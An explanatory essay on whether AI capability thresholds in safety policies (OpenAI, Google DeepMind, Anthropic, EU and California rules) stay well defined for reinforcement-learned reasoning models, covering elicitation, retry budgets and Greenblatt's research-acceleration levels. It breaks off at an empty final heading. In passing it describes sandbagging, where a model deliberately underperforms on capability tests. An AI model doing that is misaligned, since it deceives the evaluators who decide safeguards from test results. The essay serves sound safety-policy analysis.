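# Whether AI capability thresholds remain well defined for reinforcement-learned reasoning models

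## What a capability threshold is and how reasoning models are made

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. The idea entered company policy in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. According to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

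The earliest of these thresholds date from a time when a language model had roughly one trained ability and one score on a given test. Reasoning models don't fit that description well. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering, often with other AI systems supplying the data or the grades, and their scores rise with the computing power spent on each task. Companies compare a model with a threshold to decide whether to release it, how tightly to guard it and sometimes whether to continue training it, so it matters whether the comparison still has a definite answer.

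### The rule, the threat model and the test

A threshold works as an if-then rule. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. The term "capability threshold" refers to the enabling kind. Capability thresholds are appealing largely because they let a developer avoid adding heavy safeguards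 years early, and should also keep it from adding them too late.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels and ties each to operational commitments. High covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical covers capabilities that could introduce unprecedented new ones. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first model at that level, and required stronger safeguards as a result. OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework after Astra neared the cyber threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

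A capability threshold comes from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a person using an AI system, or the system acting by itself, could cause severe harm. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask where an AI would help, or begin with an ability and ask what harm it might lead to. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Google DeepMind's framework sets the threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains on April 17, 2026. Across the industry, the three threat models METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

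Researchers cannot safely cause a catastrophe to find out whether a model is capable of it, so they use a proxy test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. Researchers assemble a suite of tasks that they believe represent the dangerous ability, try to get the model to score highly on it, and map the threshold to a specific score. A low score then supports an "inability" argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability and so needs no mitigations against it.

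That argument relies heavily on low scores, but a model can score low for several reasons, including that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or further training, and seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include a commitment to it. Shah and colleagues grant that a malicious user may put in much more effort than the company's own testers do. That concession is awkward when a model's performance climbs with effort, because the safety argument then depends on how much effort the testers chose to make.

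### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists compute, risk, capability and outcome thresholds. A risk threshold would cap the probability of a given harm, as aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but developers lack the historical data to estimate such probabilities for AI. Capability thresholds have become the usual choice instead. The wording of a capability threshold determines what an evaluator has to measure, and the capability thresholds now in use fall into four kinds according to the terms they are stated in.

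Many thresholds are defined by real-world outcomes. A typical biological threshold is reached when a model could help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. Such thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI than without it. This wording describes the harm closely, but no safe test can fully reproduce the people, laboratories and materials involved, so evaluators must draw conclusions from partial evidence. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative levels of this kind, arguing that they leave room for judgement while the science is young.

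Thresholds for AI research more often specify a speed-up over a baseline, stated as how much faster a company's research goes with AI or how many staff the AI is worth. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model's effect to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer. Any such comparison depends on what the researchers have without the model. The baseline may be static (fixed at a past date) or marginal (whatever tools are already available in the world). In mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft compared a model with current tools, including open-weight models. Both choices have drawbacks, which also apply to uplift thresholds. A company that keeps a static baseline may fall behind rivals with laxer safeguards.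 A marginal baseline can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each successive model adds too little danger to count as new, but the total grows.

Developers state other thresholds as benchmark or task scores. According to METR, the policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike those of most other companies. A score means little without the protocol, which is the set of choices about how evaluators run a test: the budget, the software around the model, the number of attempts, the feedback and the scoring rule. Outcome thresholds also depend on the protocol once a developer maps them to a score.

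The last kind of threshold is stated in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can estimate this figure without testing the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls compute an imperfect proxy, best used as a first filter, because smaller models may have harmful capabilities and some large models may have only benign ones.

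### How developers make a reasoning model

The work starts with pretraining. A network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, processes an enormous body of text in tokens (word fragments) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The standard score for this stage is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

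$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens})\right).$$

A perfect predictor scores 1. On average, a model that scores 8 is as uncertain as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity, in combination with other evaluations, as the basis for capability limits that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which come later in the process.

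After pretraining, developers usually train the model on worked examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers favour tasks with results that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests.

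For one maths problem, the model might write sixteen attempts, each a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. If four are right, the grader gives those four a 1 and the other twelve a 0, so the average is 0.25. A common version of the method then weights each attempt by its score minus the average (often with some rescaling), so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. Training repeats this process over many thousands of problems.

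In this basic form, the grader checks only the answer, not the steps that led to it. Training can therefore reinforce any habit that makes correct answers more likely, such as rechecking a step or dropping a bad approach, without anyone having specified it. These habits tend to make the chain of text longer. The model learns nothing from a problem when all sixteen attempts fail or all succeed, because no attempt then scores differently from the average. It learns from problems that it solves some of the time, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes as the frontier of the model's learning process.

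Good problems of that sort are scarce and take people a long time to write, so developers often use other AI systems to help. One model may write new problems and the tests for checking answers to them. A stronger model may write solutions for a weaker one to imitate, which is called distillation. Where a task has no answer key, as with a research summary, a model can grade the attempts against a list of criteria. Training then rewards whatever the grading model accepts, including mistakes. Part of the finished model's ability therefore comes from these other models and the computing power they used.

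Once training ends the parameters stay fixed, but the performance doesn't. Whoever runs the model decides how much test-time compute to spend, that is, how much computing power goes into each task. One way to spend it is on longer reasoning. The limit there is the token budget, the most text that the model may read and write during one attempt. Another way is to have the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

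$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses this formula to separate what it calls accuracy, the chance of success on a single attempt, from capability, which concerns whether a correct answer is among the responses the model can generate. More attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that comes with tests but not for an essay question. Testing a model that acts in steps also involves choosing a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory. The same parameters can therefore produce very different scores, and a threshold defined only for "the model" does not specify which score counts.

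### What "well defined" means

A threshold must meet three requirements to be well defined enough for a safety rule, and it can meet one while failing another.

Specification means that the threshold states which measurement, under which conditions, would put a model over the line. "60 per cent on this test" may not be specific enough. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out that a fall in a pass rate can mean lost ability, where the model now fails certain tasks every time, or lost reliability, where it succeeds on one try and fails on the next. On a test of ten tasks with four attempts at each, a model scores 60 per cent if it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. A model also scores 60 per cent if it has 24 successes spread over nine tasks, none of which it solves all four times. An employer who needs dependable work would want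 the first model, while an attacker who can retry would want the second because it can solve more of the tasks.

Agreement requires that two competent teams with the same model, the same threshold and enough time reach the same verdict on whether the model has crossed it. The perplexity values that OpenAI published do not meet this requirement, however they are interpreted, because they come from the company's internal code and, InfoCom reports, outsiders cannot verify them. Teams could also disagree when a verdict rests partly on judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) drew on internal evaluations and expert assessments to conclude that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That conclusion may well have been prudent, but two careful teams with identical test results could differ on how much evidence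 it takes to rule something out.

Tracking requires that models above the threshold be more dangerous, in the way the threat model describes, than models below it, and that this remain true when training methods change. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk, because a system's effect also depends on how people use it after release. Reinforcement learning can weaken the link between test scores and danger. Heavy training on tasks that resemble the test can raise the score more than the danger, and a test with a small token budget can keep the score low as the danger grows.

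The four kinds of threshold meet these demands to different degrees. Training compute can be counted, so a compute threshold is fairly easy to specify and agree on, but it is weak on tracking. A threshold based on an outcome, such as a novice building a weapon, is stronger on tracking because it is defined by the danger itself. It is harder to specify, however, and evaluators can disagree for months about whether a model has reached it. The Code of Practice's requirement that tiers be measurable addresses specification and may help with agreement, but it doesn't improve tracking.

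### What it is for a model to have a capability

All of this presupposes some idea of what it means to have an ability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an old philosophical analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More precisely, a model can do a task when there is some set of background conditions under which, across many instances of the task, its output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing the task.

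The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that prints random tokens has some chance of answering any question correctly, but few people would credit it with abilities. The clause about explanation replaces "trying", so the definition doesn't assume that a model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether a model meets this clause by altering the question. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will be correct when asked for 23 plus 34. If the 23 is changed to 24, the model should still output 57, which shows that it was not adding.

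Their clause is useful in safety testing. When a model refuses a request or underperforms on purpose ("sandbagging", which OpenAI lists among its research areas), its failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability. On this account, an evaluator should discard the attempt before counting successes.

Background conditions are everything about the test except the model itself, which Harding and Sharadin identify with its parameters and architecture. These conditions include the prompt and the procedure for sampling an answer. The definition requires only that some suitable set of conditions exist, so it fits the practice of elicitation. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of models should look for the conditions that suit each model best, even if they differ between models.

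A threshold that refers to "some set of background conditions" is incomplete unless it also says how large a budget those conditions may include. Suppose that a model writes a working exploit for a certain kind of software flaw on 2 per cent of its attempts, and that running the exploit shows at once whether it works. Given one attempt per program, the model nearly always fails. Given 200 attempts, the same model with the same parameters succeeds on about 98 per cent of the programs, since 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98. Whether it has the ability therefore depends on whether the admissible conditions include 200 attempts and an automatic check or only a single attempt. With no limit on the budget, the model would count as able to do nearly any checkable task on which it has more than a zero chance of success. Harding and Sharadin allow that very elaborate software around a model is best treated as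 creating a new model. On that reading, a duty that attaches to the original model might not apply to the combination of model, repeated attempts and checker.

Machine-learning researchers have set the boundary at different success rates. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats a task as effectively impossible for a model when its chance of success is below about 0.023, roughly the highest rate compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with no successes in 128 attempts. It calls a task feasible only when the chance is high enough for the model to solve it reliably within a finite compute budget. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a question as within a model's reach once the chance exceeds a small cut-off, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. The exploit-writing model, with a 0.02 chance of success, is therefore incapable under the first paper's rule but capable under the second's.

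The threat model is a better basis for a safety threshold's limit than either of these cut-offs, which were not chosen with attackers in mind. Harding and Sharadin note that how reliable a model must be depends on the ability in question, and that with some harmful abilities a single success is cause for concern. They also separate what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular deployment, where a customer controls the prompt and the developer fixes everything else. A customer of a chat service has to work within the company's limits on length and number of attempts, but a government that has stolen the parameters can make as many attempts as it likes. A threshold meant to guard against that theft therefore needs to specify a larger budget.

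## Levels defined by how much AI speeds up research labor

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes in some detail how to measure an AI by how much it speeds up research. Greenblatt wrote it to give people a shared way of referring to levels of AI ability when they discuss misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Although this is one researcher's proposal and not a company's policy, Anthropic and OpenAI state some of their thresholds in similar terms, so a problem with Greenblatt's definition may also affect theirs.

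### The definition and its conditions

Under Greenblatt's definition, AI tools accelerate AI research labor Y times if they help a company trying to make more powerful AIs as much as having its employees run Y times faster would. The acceleration is the Y at which the company's managers would be equally happy to keep the tools or to give them up and have every employee think, type and hold meetings Y times faster.

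Under the offer, the company may spend as much on running AI assistance as it spends on salaries, so help that would require a far larger budget doesn't count. The sped-up employees can use only AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT came out. The company also gets a reasonable period, such as six months, to integrate the new AI and use it widely, but the AI's fine-tuning and elicitation stay fixed during that time. Hardware research doesn't count, which Greenblatt calls a pragmatic simplification.

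This definition is more fully specified than a bare test score, which leaves all of this open. But the definition covers only labor. A company with a 5x labor acceleration won't necessarily do its research five times as fast, because experiments also need computing power, and faster staff don't speed up the chips.

### Four levels

Greenblatt names AI systems by how much they speed up research labor, so a "3x AI" speeds it up threefold. He describes a 3x AI as feeling about as smart as a weak junior engineer, in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but much more knowledgeable, very fast and very persistent. It also sometimes does really stupid things. A 10x AI feels about as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the same advantages in knowledge and speed, but is still somewhat less robust than a person.

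The next level is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI), which beats the best human experts at virtually every task that can be done remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. The experts may use only the AI of January 2023, since an expert who passed every question to the newest AI would always tie with it. Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as the expert. He relaxed this after publication because he realised that once AIs dominate the experts, wages should fall and computing costs should rise until employers hardly care which they hire.

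Very generally superhuman AI, the highest level, greatly exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt says little about it and thinks labor acceleration becomes a less helpful measure once human cognitive work is obsolete. He expects 3x AIs to arrive more than a year before this level. He later wished he had included a level for AIs that can fully automate AI research, which he would probably place below TEDAI.

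These descriptions are guesses, and one of them already looks doubtful. Greenblatt tentatively matched a 3x AI with tasks that take a person about four hours. According to *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), by April 2026 Anthropic's best internal model probably matched a randomly selected company engineer on internal tasks of around five hours, yet AI tools had made engineering at the company only about 1.6 times as productive. The two task lengths are based on different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an AI can handle fairly long tasks well before it triples the value of the staff.

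Greenblatt had already rejected task length as the basis for his levels. The t-AGI scheme rates an AI by the length of task, t, on which it keeps up with human experts. He doubted that task length would be the key variable and didn't know how anyone would measure it even in principle. A commenter on his post added that success on a task also depends on how much test-time compute the AI may use. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels were undefined above the third level, and Greenblatt had seen uncertainty about the higher levels cause confusion. He expected people to disagree radically about purely qualitative descriptions, and commenters on his post did. One thought that OpenAI's o3 might already feel as smart as a junior hire at Google's 60th percentile.

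The closest alternative to labor acceleration as a measure is the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which arguably matters most for safety. Greenblatt avoided it because it depends on both what an AI can do and circumstances outside the AI, such as how much a shortage of computing power slows research and how much progress comes from buying more computing power.

### From faster labor to faster progress

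Greenblatt's own estimates show how much those circumstances matter. In 2024 he assumed that two fifths of AI progress came from software, meaning better algorithms, and that the other three fifths would go on at the same pace whatever the staff did. A 3x AI adds two units of research labor to the one unit the company already had. Some of that addition goes to waste because staff have to wait for computing power, and Greenblatt put the loss at about 25 per cent. Software progress therefore runs at 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 times its old speed, and overall progress at

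$$\frac{2}{5}\times\bigl(2\times(1-0.25)+1\bigr)+\frac{3}{5}=1.6$$

times its old speed. With no loss the answer would be 1.8, and with a 50 per cent loss it would be 1.4.

Greenblatt estimated that a 10x AI would make overall progress 3.2 times as fast. Under the formula, that implies a loss of about 39 per cent, up from 25 per cent. The increase fits his explanation that computing power becomes a tighter bottleneck with each doubling of labor. He also mentioned a cruder rule, in which software progress speeds up by the square root of the labor multiplier. For a 3x AI, that makes software progress 1.73 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

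In April 2026 he used another formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Mythos Preview. If a company's staff ran X times faster and it also had X times the computing power for experiments, its research should go X times faster. One simple function with this property is

$$\text{research speed}=\text{labor}^{0.55}\times\text{compute}^{0.45}.$$

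With computing power unchanged, a 4x labor acceleration makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt now attributed two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast. He was unsure of the exponents and considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. Applying each rule to the 3x and 10x levels gives these speeds for overall progress:

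| Labor acceleration | 2024 estimate | Square-root rule | 2026 formula | 2026 formula, labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 10x | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 to 3.7 |

Two people who agree that a system is a 10x AI could therefore disagree by a factor of two about its effect on progress. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest testing one's views by comparing today's laboratories with an imaginary one that has the same total computing power but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects the imaginary laboratory to make substantially less progress on algorithms should also expect a large gain from adding many automated researchers. This comparison may help people make their views consistent, but it doesn't determine the exponents.

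The labor acceleration needed to double AI progress depends on what counts as progress. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses Greenblatt's exponents and finds that doubling the speed of research takes about a 3.5x labor acceleration. Greenblatt's figure for a doubling is about 5.3x, because he also counts the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster labor doesn't affect. A threshold stated in terms of labor avoids this ambiguity and the dispute over exponents.

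### When AI is part of the training process

A reader commenting on Greenblatt's 2024 post raises a problem specific to reasoning models. These models are trained using data and grades from other AIs, but the fast employees in Greenblatt's comparison have no AI newer than January 2023. To match the actual company, they would have to build a similarly capable model on the same budget without that help.

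The commenter wasn't sure that double-speed staff could make up for losing the AI. The current way of training reasoning models might not work at all without AI-made data and AI grading. The company would then have to find a different approach, which might be so much worse that even double-speed staff couldn't close the gap. In that case the managers would choose the AI over the double-speed staff, which by definition makes the AI worth more than a 2x acceleration.

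The AI needn't be very capable. The commenter's example is GPT-4.1, or whatever model was used to train the first reasoning model. Such a model would already be past 2x and approaching the level Greenblatt compared to a junior engineer, even if it helped the staff little with their own work. The commenter thought this didn't match the intuition Greenblatt was trying to convey.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a reasoning model when its staff work at normal speed and an older AI grades the model's attempts. With staff working twice as fast and no AI in the training process, it would take 18 months. The company prefers 12 months to 18, so the older AI counts as more than a 2x speedup of research labor, even though the staff worked at normal speed.

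How much more depends on what fills the 18 months. If the work depends only on the speed of the staff, 18 months at double speed equals 36 months at normal speed, and the staff would have to work at three times normal speed to finish in 12. The older AI is then a 3x AI. If 6 of the 18 months go to computer runs that faster staff can't shorten, the other 12 months equal 24 months of normal-speed work. The staff would have to do that work in 6 months, so the same AI is a 4x AI. If computer runs take up 12 of the 18 months, no staff speed is high enough and the acceleration has no finite value. The same is true if the approach without AI can never produce as good a model.

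So the definition can overrate an old model or, worse, fail to give a number at all. That failure may come from the same computing bottleneck that Greenblatt hoped to avoid by measuring labor.

The premise is uncertain, as the commenter admitted, and it probably applies more to training on research summaries than on maths problems, which don't need an AI grader. Under Greenblatt's conditions, the fast staff would also have the AI of January 2023, which could have done some grading, though badly. Grading many millions of attempts could cost more than the company's salaries, and his definition, which caps spending, doesn't specify whether that cost counts as AI assistance or as part of training.

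### Counting only the work that employees would do

Greenblatt replied that he had meant to count only AIs accelerating work that employees might do or would typically do. He pointed out that using AIs to generate data or evaluate answers includes reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained generates the attempts it learns from. A definition that barred the fast staff from all these uses would prevent them from doing reinforcement learning as well as from using AI assistants.

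Under the revised definition, the company in the example keeps its AI grader whichever option it takes. It gives up only the help that staff get with their own work. If the project takes 13 months without this help instead of 12, and staff speed sets the pace, employees would have to work 13/12 times as fast to make up the month, so the older AI gives an acceleration of about 1.08x. That figure is sensible for a model that helps the staff only a little. The revision also removes the cases with no finite answer, because the company no longer has to do without its training method.

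This makes the definition less precise, as Greenblatt conceded. People can also grade research summaries, but not very many. Suppose the staff would have graded 2,000 summaries by hand and the AI grades 2 million. The AI's work on 2,000 of them presumably counts and the rest doesn't, but the staff might instead have graded 10,000, hired contractors, or dropped the idea. If the project would take 15 months without the AI's share of such work, the acceleration is 1.25x instead of 1.08x, and two careful evaluators could reach either figure.

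What employees "typically" do also changes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline at leading companies. Once AIs have done all the grading at a company for several years, grading is no longer something its employees typically do. The AI's contribution could then no longer be counted, although neither the AI nor its usefulness has changed. Fixing a date for "typically", as Greenblatt did for the baseline, would prevent this but would tie the measure to a list of tasks that becomes steadily less relevant.

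Greenblatt also offered a narrower version that covers only research engineering. An AI accelerates this work X times if it is as useful as making research engineers X times more productive. If engineering takes up half of the 13-month project, the AI must have cut engineering from 6.5 months to 5.5 to save the month, so X is about 1.2. This version has a clearer scope, and researchers could in principle measure X with uplift trials, in which engineers do randomly selected tasks with AI and the rest without.

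Trials are preferable to asking people, who can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. Kwa recalls a METR trial from early 2025 in which open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. But METR has since found that developers now prefer working with AI so strongly that it can't run a randomised trial. The narrow version also leaves out decisions about which experiments are worth doing, and Greenblatt himself considered it less meaningful in the longer term.

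### An AI that mass-produces training environments

The commenter accepted the clarification but noted that the definition could now fail in the opposite direction. An AI might be fairly poor at the tasks people typically do but extremely good at producing new training environments. An environment consists of a task for a model to practise on, the software it works in and a grader to score its attempts. If a large supply of environments proved useful enough, such an AI could set off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs at an ever faster pace, while still counting as less than 2x.

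Suppose a new AI of this kind cuts the invented company's 12-month project to 6 months but helps the staff with their own work no more than the old AI did. Without that help, the project would take 6.5 months, so the acceleration is again about 1.08x. The research-engineering version again gives about 1.2x, unless building environments counts as engineering, which is debatable because engineers build some of them. A safety duty that began at 2x would not apply, even though the company was now making models twice as fast.

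The commenter thought such an AI was not too likely in the short term and called the revised definition "probably kind of reasonable for now". The closest example in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, is an AI that generates millions of worked examples to teach other models new techniques for which no body of human text exists. Human staff would not write these by hand. Forethought thinks this task would meaningfully slow progress, and expects data shortages to slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

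The exchange ended with a proposal that an AI would reach the level if it either doubled the speed of labor that humans would otherwise do or made AI progress as a whole more than 1.5 times as fast. The environment-making AI now qualifies, because it doubled the speed of progress. The progress test matters only for AIs that help in some way other than assisting staff. An AI that only assists staff would meet the labor test first, because by Greenblatt's 2024 formula, with the same 25 per cent loss, a 2x labor acceleration gives only 1.3x progress.

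But "1.5 times as fast" needs a baseline too, and the proposal doesn't include one. Whether the older AI that only grades attempts qualifies depends on which baseline is used. In the simplest version of the example, a company with normal-speed staff and no AI in its training process would need 36 months. Progress with the older AI is three times as fast as that, so the older AI qualifies, which is the result that Greenblatt's revision had removed. If the baseline is last year's pace, and that was also one model every 12 months, progress hasn't sped up and the older AI doesn't qualify. A baseline that moves forward each year can also miss a large cumulative speedup. If progress became 1.4 times as fast every year, the company would never meet the test, although after three years it would be moving about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about risk creep applies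 here largely unchanged.

The proposal also leaves open whether the speed-up must come from the use of AI or may have any cause. If it must come from AI, evaluators have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without it, which was the original difficulty. Allowing any cause makes the test much easier to apply, but a company could then meet it by buying chips. Suppose, roughly in line with Greenblatt's 2024 assumptions, that growth in computing power accounts for three fifths of progress. If that growth ran about 1.8 times as fast as before, overall progress would reach 1.5x with no change in the AI. The test might still be acceptable as a safety rule, since very fast progress is a reason for caution whatever causes it, but it would no longer measure what a model can do.

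### Later versions and estimates

Greenblatt still uses the idea but now calls it "serial labor acceleration". In the 2026 version from Redwood Research, people at a company compare their current situation with one in which everyone works X times faster but has no AI assistance, or has only the AI of 2020. This moves the baseline back by more than two years. The short statement also omits the spending cap, the six months of adaptation, and the restriction to work that employees would typically do. "No AI assistance" could mean that staff lose only their coding tools, or that they lose the AI graders as well. On the broader reading, the commenter's objection applies again, and more strongly, because a company limited to the AI of 2020 would have even less to train a reasoning model with.

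The 2026 version does clear up another confusion, about what people mean when they say AI has made them "4x more productive". They could mean that AI is as valuable as having four times the staff, which is much less useful than having the same staff work four times as fast. They could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Or they could mean the share of the work that AIs do, such as the fraction of code they write, which is hard to convert into a speedup.

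These meanings give very different numbers. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that workers might say their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but would trade their AI tools for a speed-up of only about 1.6 times. The first number is higher because people have changed what they work on. They do more of the tasks that AI makes easy, including some of little value, and take on others that they couldn't have done on their own.

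Estimates for Anthropic in the spring and early summer of 2026 correspondingly vary widely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports an informal survey in which the company's researchers gave estimates for Mythos Preview with a geometric mean of 4x. Greenblatt's best guess was about 1.55x, which he described as low-confidence and imprecise. Kwa estimated roughly 2.5x, starting from the amount of code that people at Anthropic produce. A threshold at 2x or 3x would fall within this range.

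Kwa's method shows what it takes to get from something countable to an acceleration. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

$$8^{0.5}\approx 2.83.$$

The result stays within about 3 per cent of this figure for a fairly wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other research work. It is more sensitive to code quality. If AI-written code needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure Kwa takes from METR's early-2025 trial, a more detailed version of the model gives between 1.84x and 2.08x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa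 notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Kwa's baseline is the period from 2021 to 2024, while Greenblatt has used January 2023 and, later, 2020 or no AI at all. Kwa's method also depends on counting code that staff merge, so it fits Greenblatt's narrower definitions best. The count would exclude an AI's work grading millions of training attempts during the quarter, even if that work contributed greatly to the next model.

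## Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. The first is that the company's models become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. An AI that helps a company mainly by grading training attempts would barely affect a count of merged code, but its contribution ought to register under the second criterion, which concerns how fast AI itself improves.

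An acceleration is dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best stretch it has seen without such help, over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering caused much of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

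Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Scaleups multiply, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in one year, not 18-fold.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine any Risk Report whose public version leaves out important information. Anthropic publishes these reports on its models' dangers every three to six months. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.

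### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that advances AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for models that could dramatically speed up effective scaling. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged in its policy updates that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

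Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Anthropic called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the two readings differ considerably. Under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, staff working twice as fast make AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

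The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which a chip shortage would halve the pace of progress but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the trend would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel out. The threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, and the company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

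That decision keeps the threshold close to its purpose, but it leaves out how much the company has come to depend on AI. If the chip shortage ended, progress could double within months with no change in the AI tools, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the tools or the chips caused the increase.

### What replaced the automated tests

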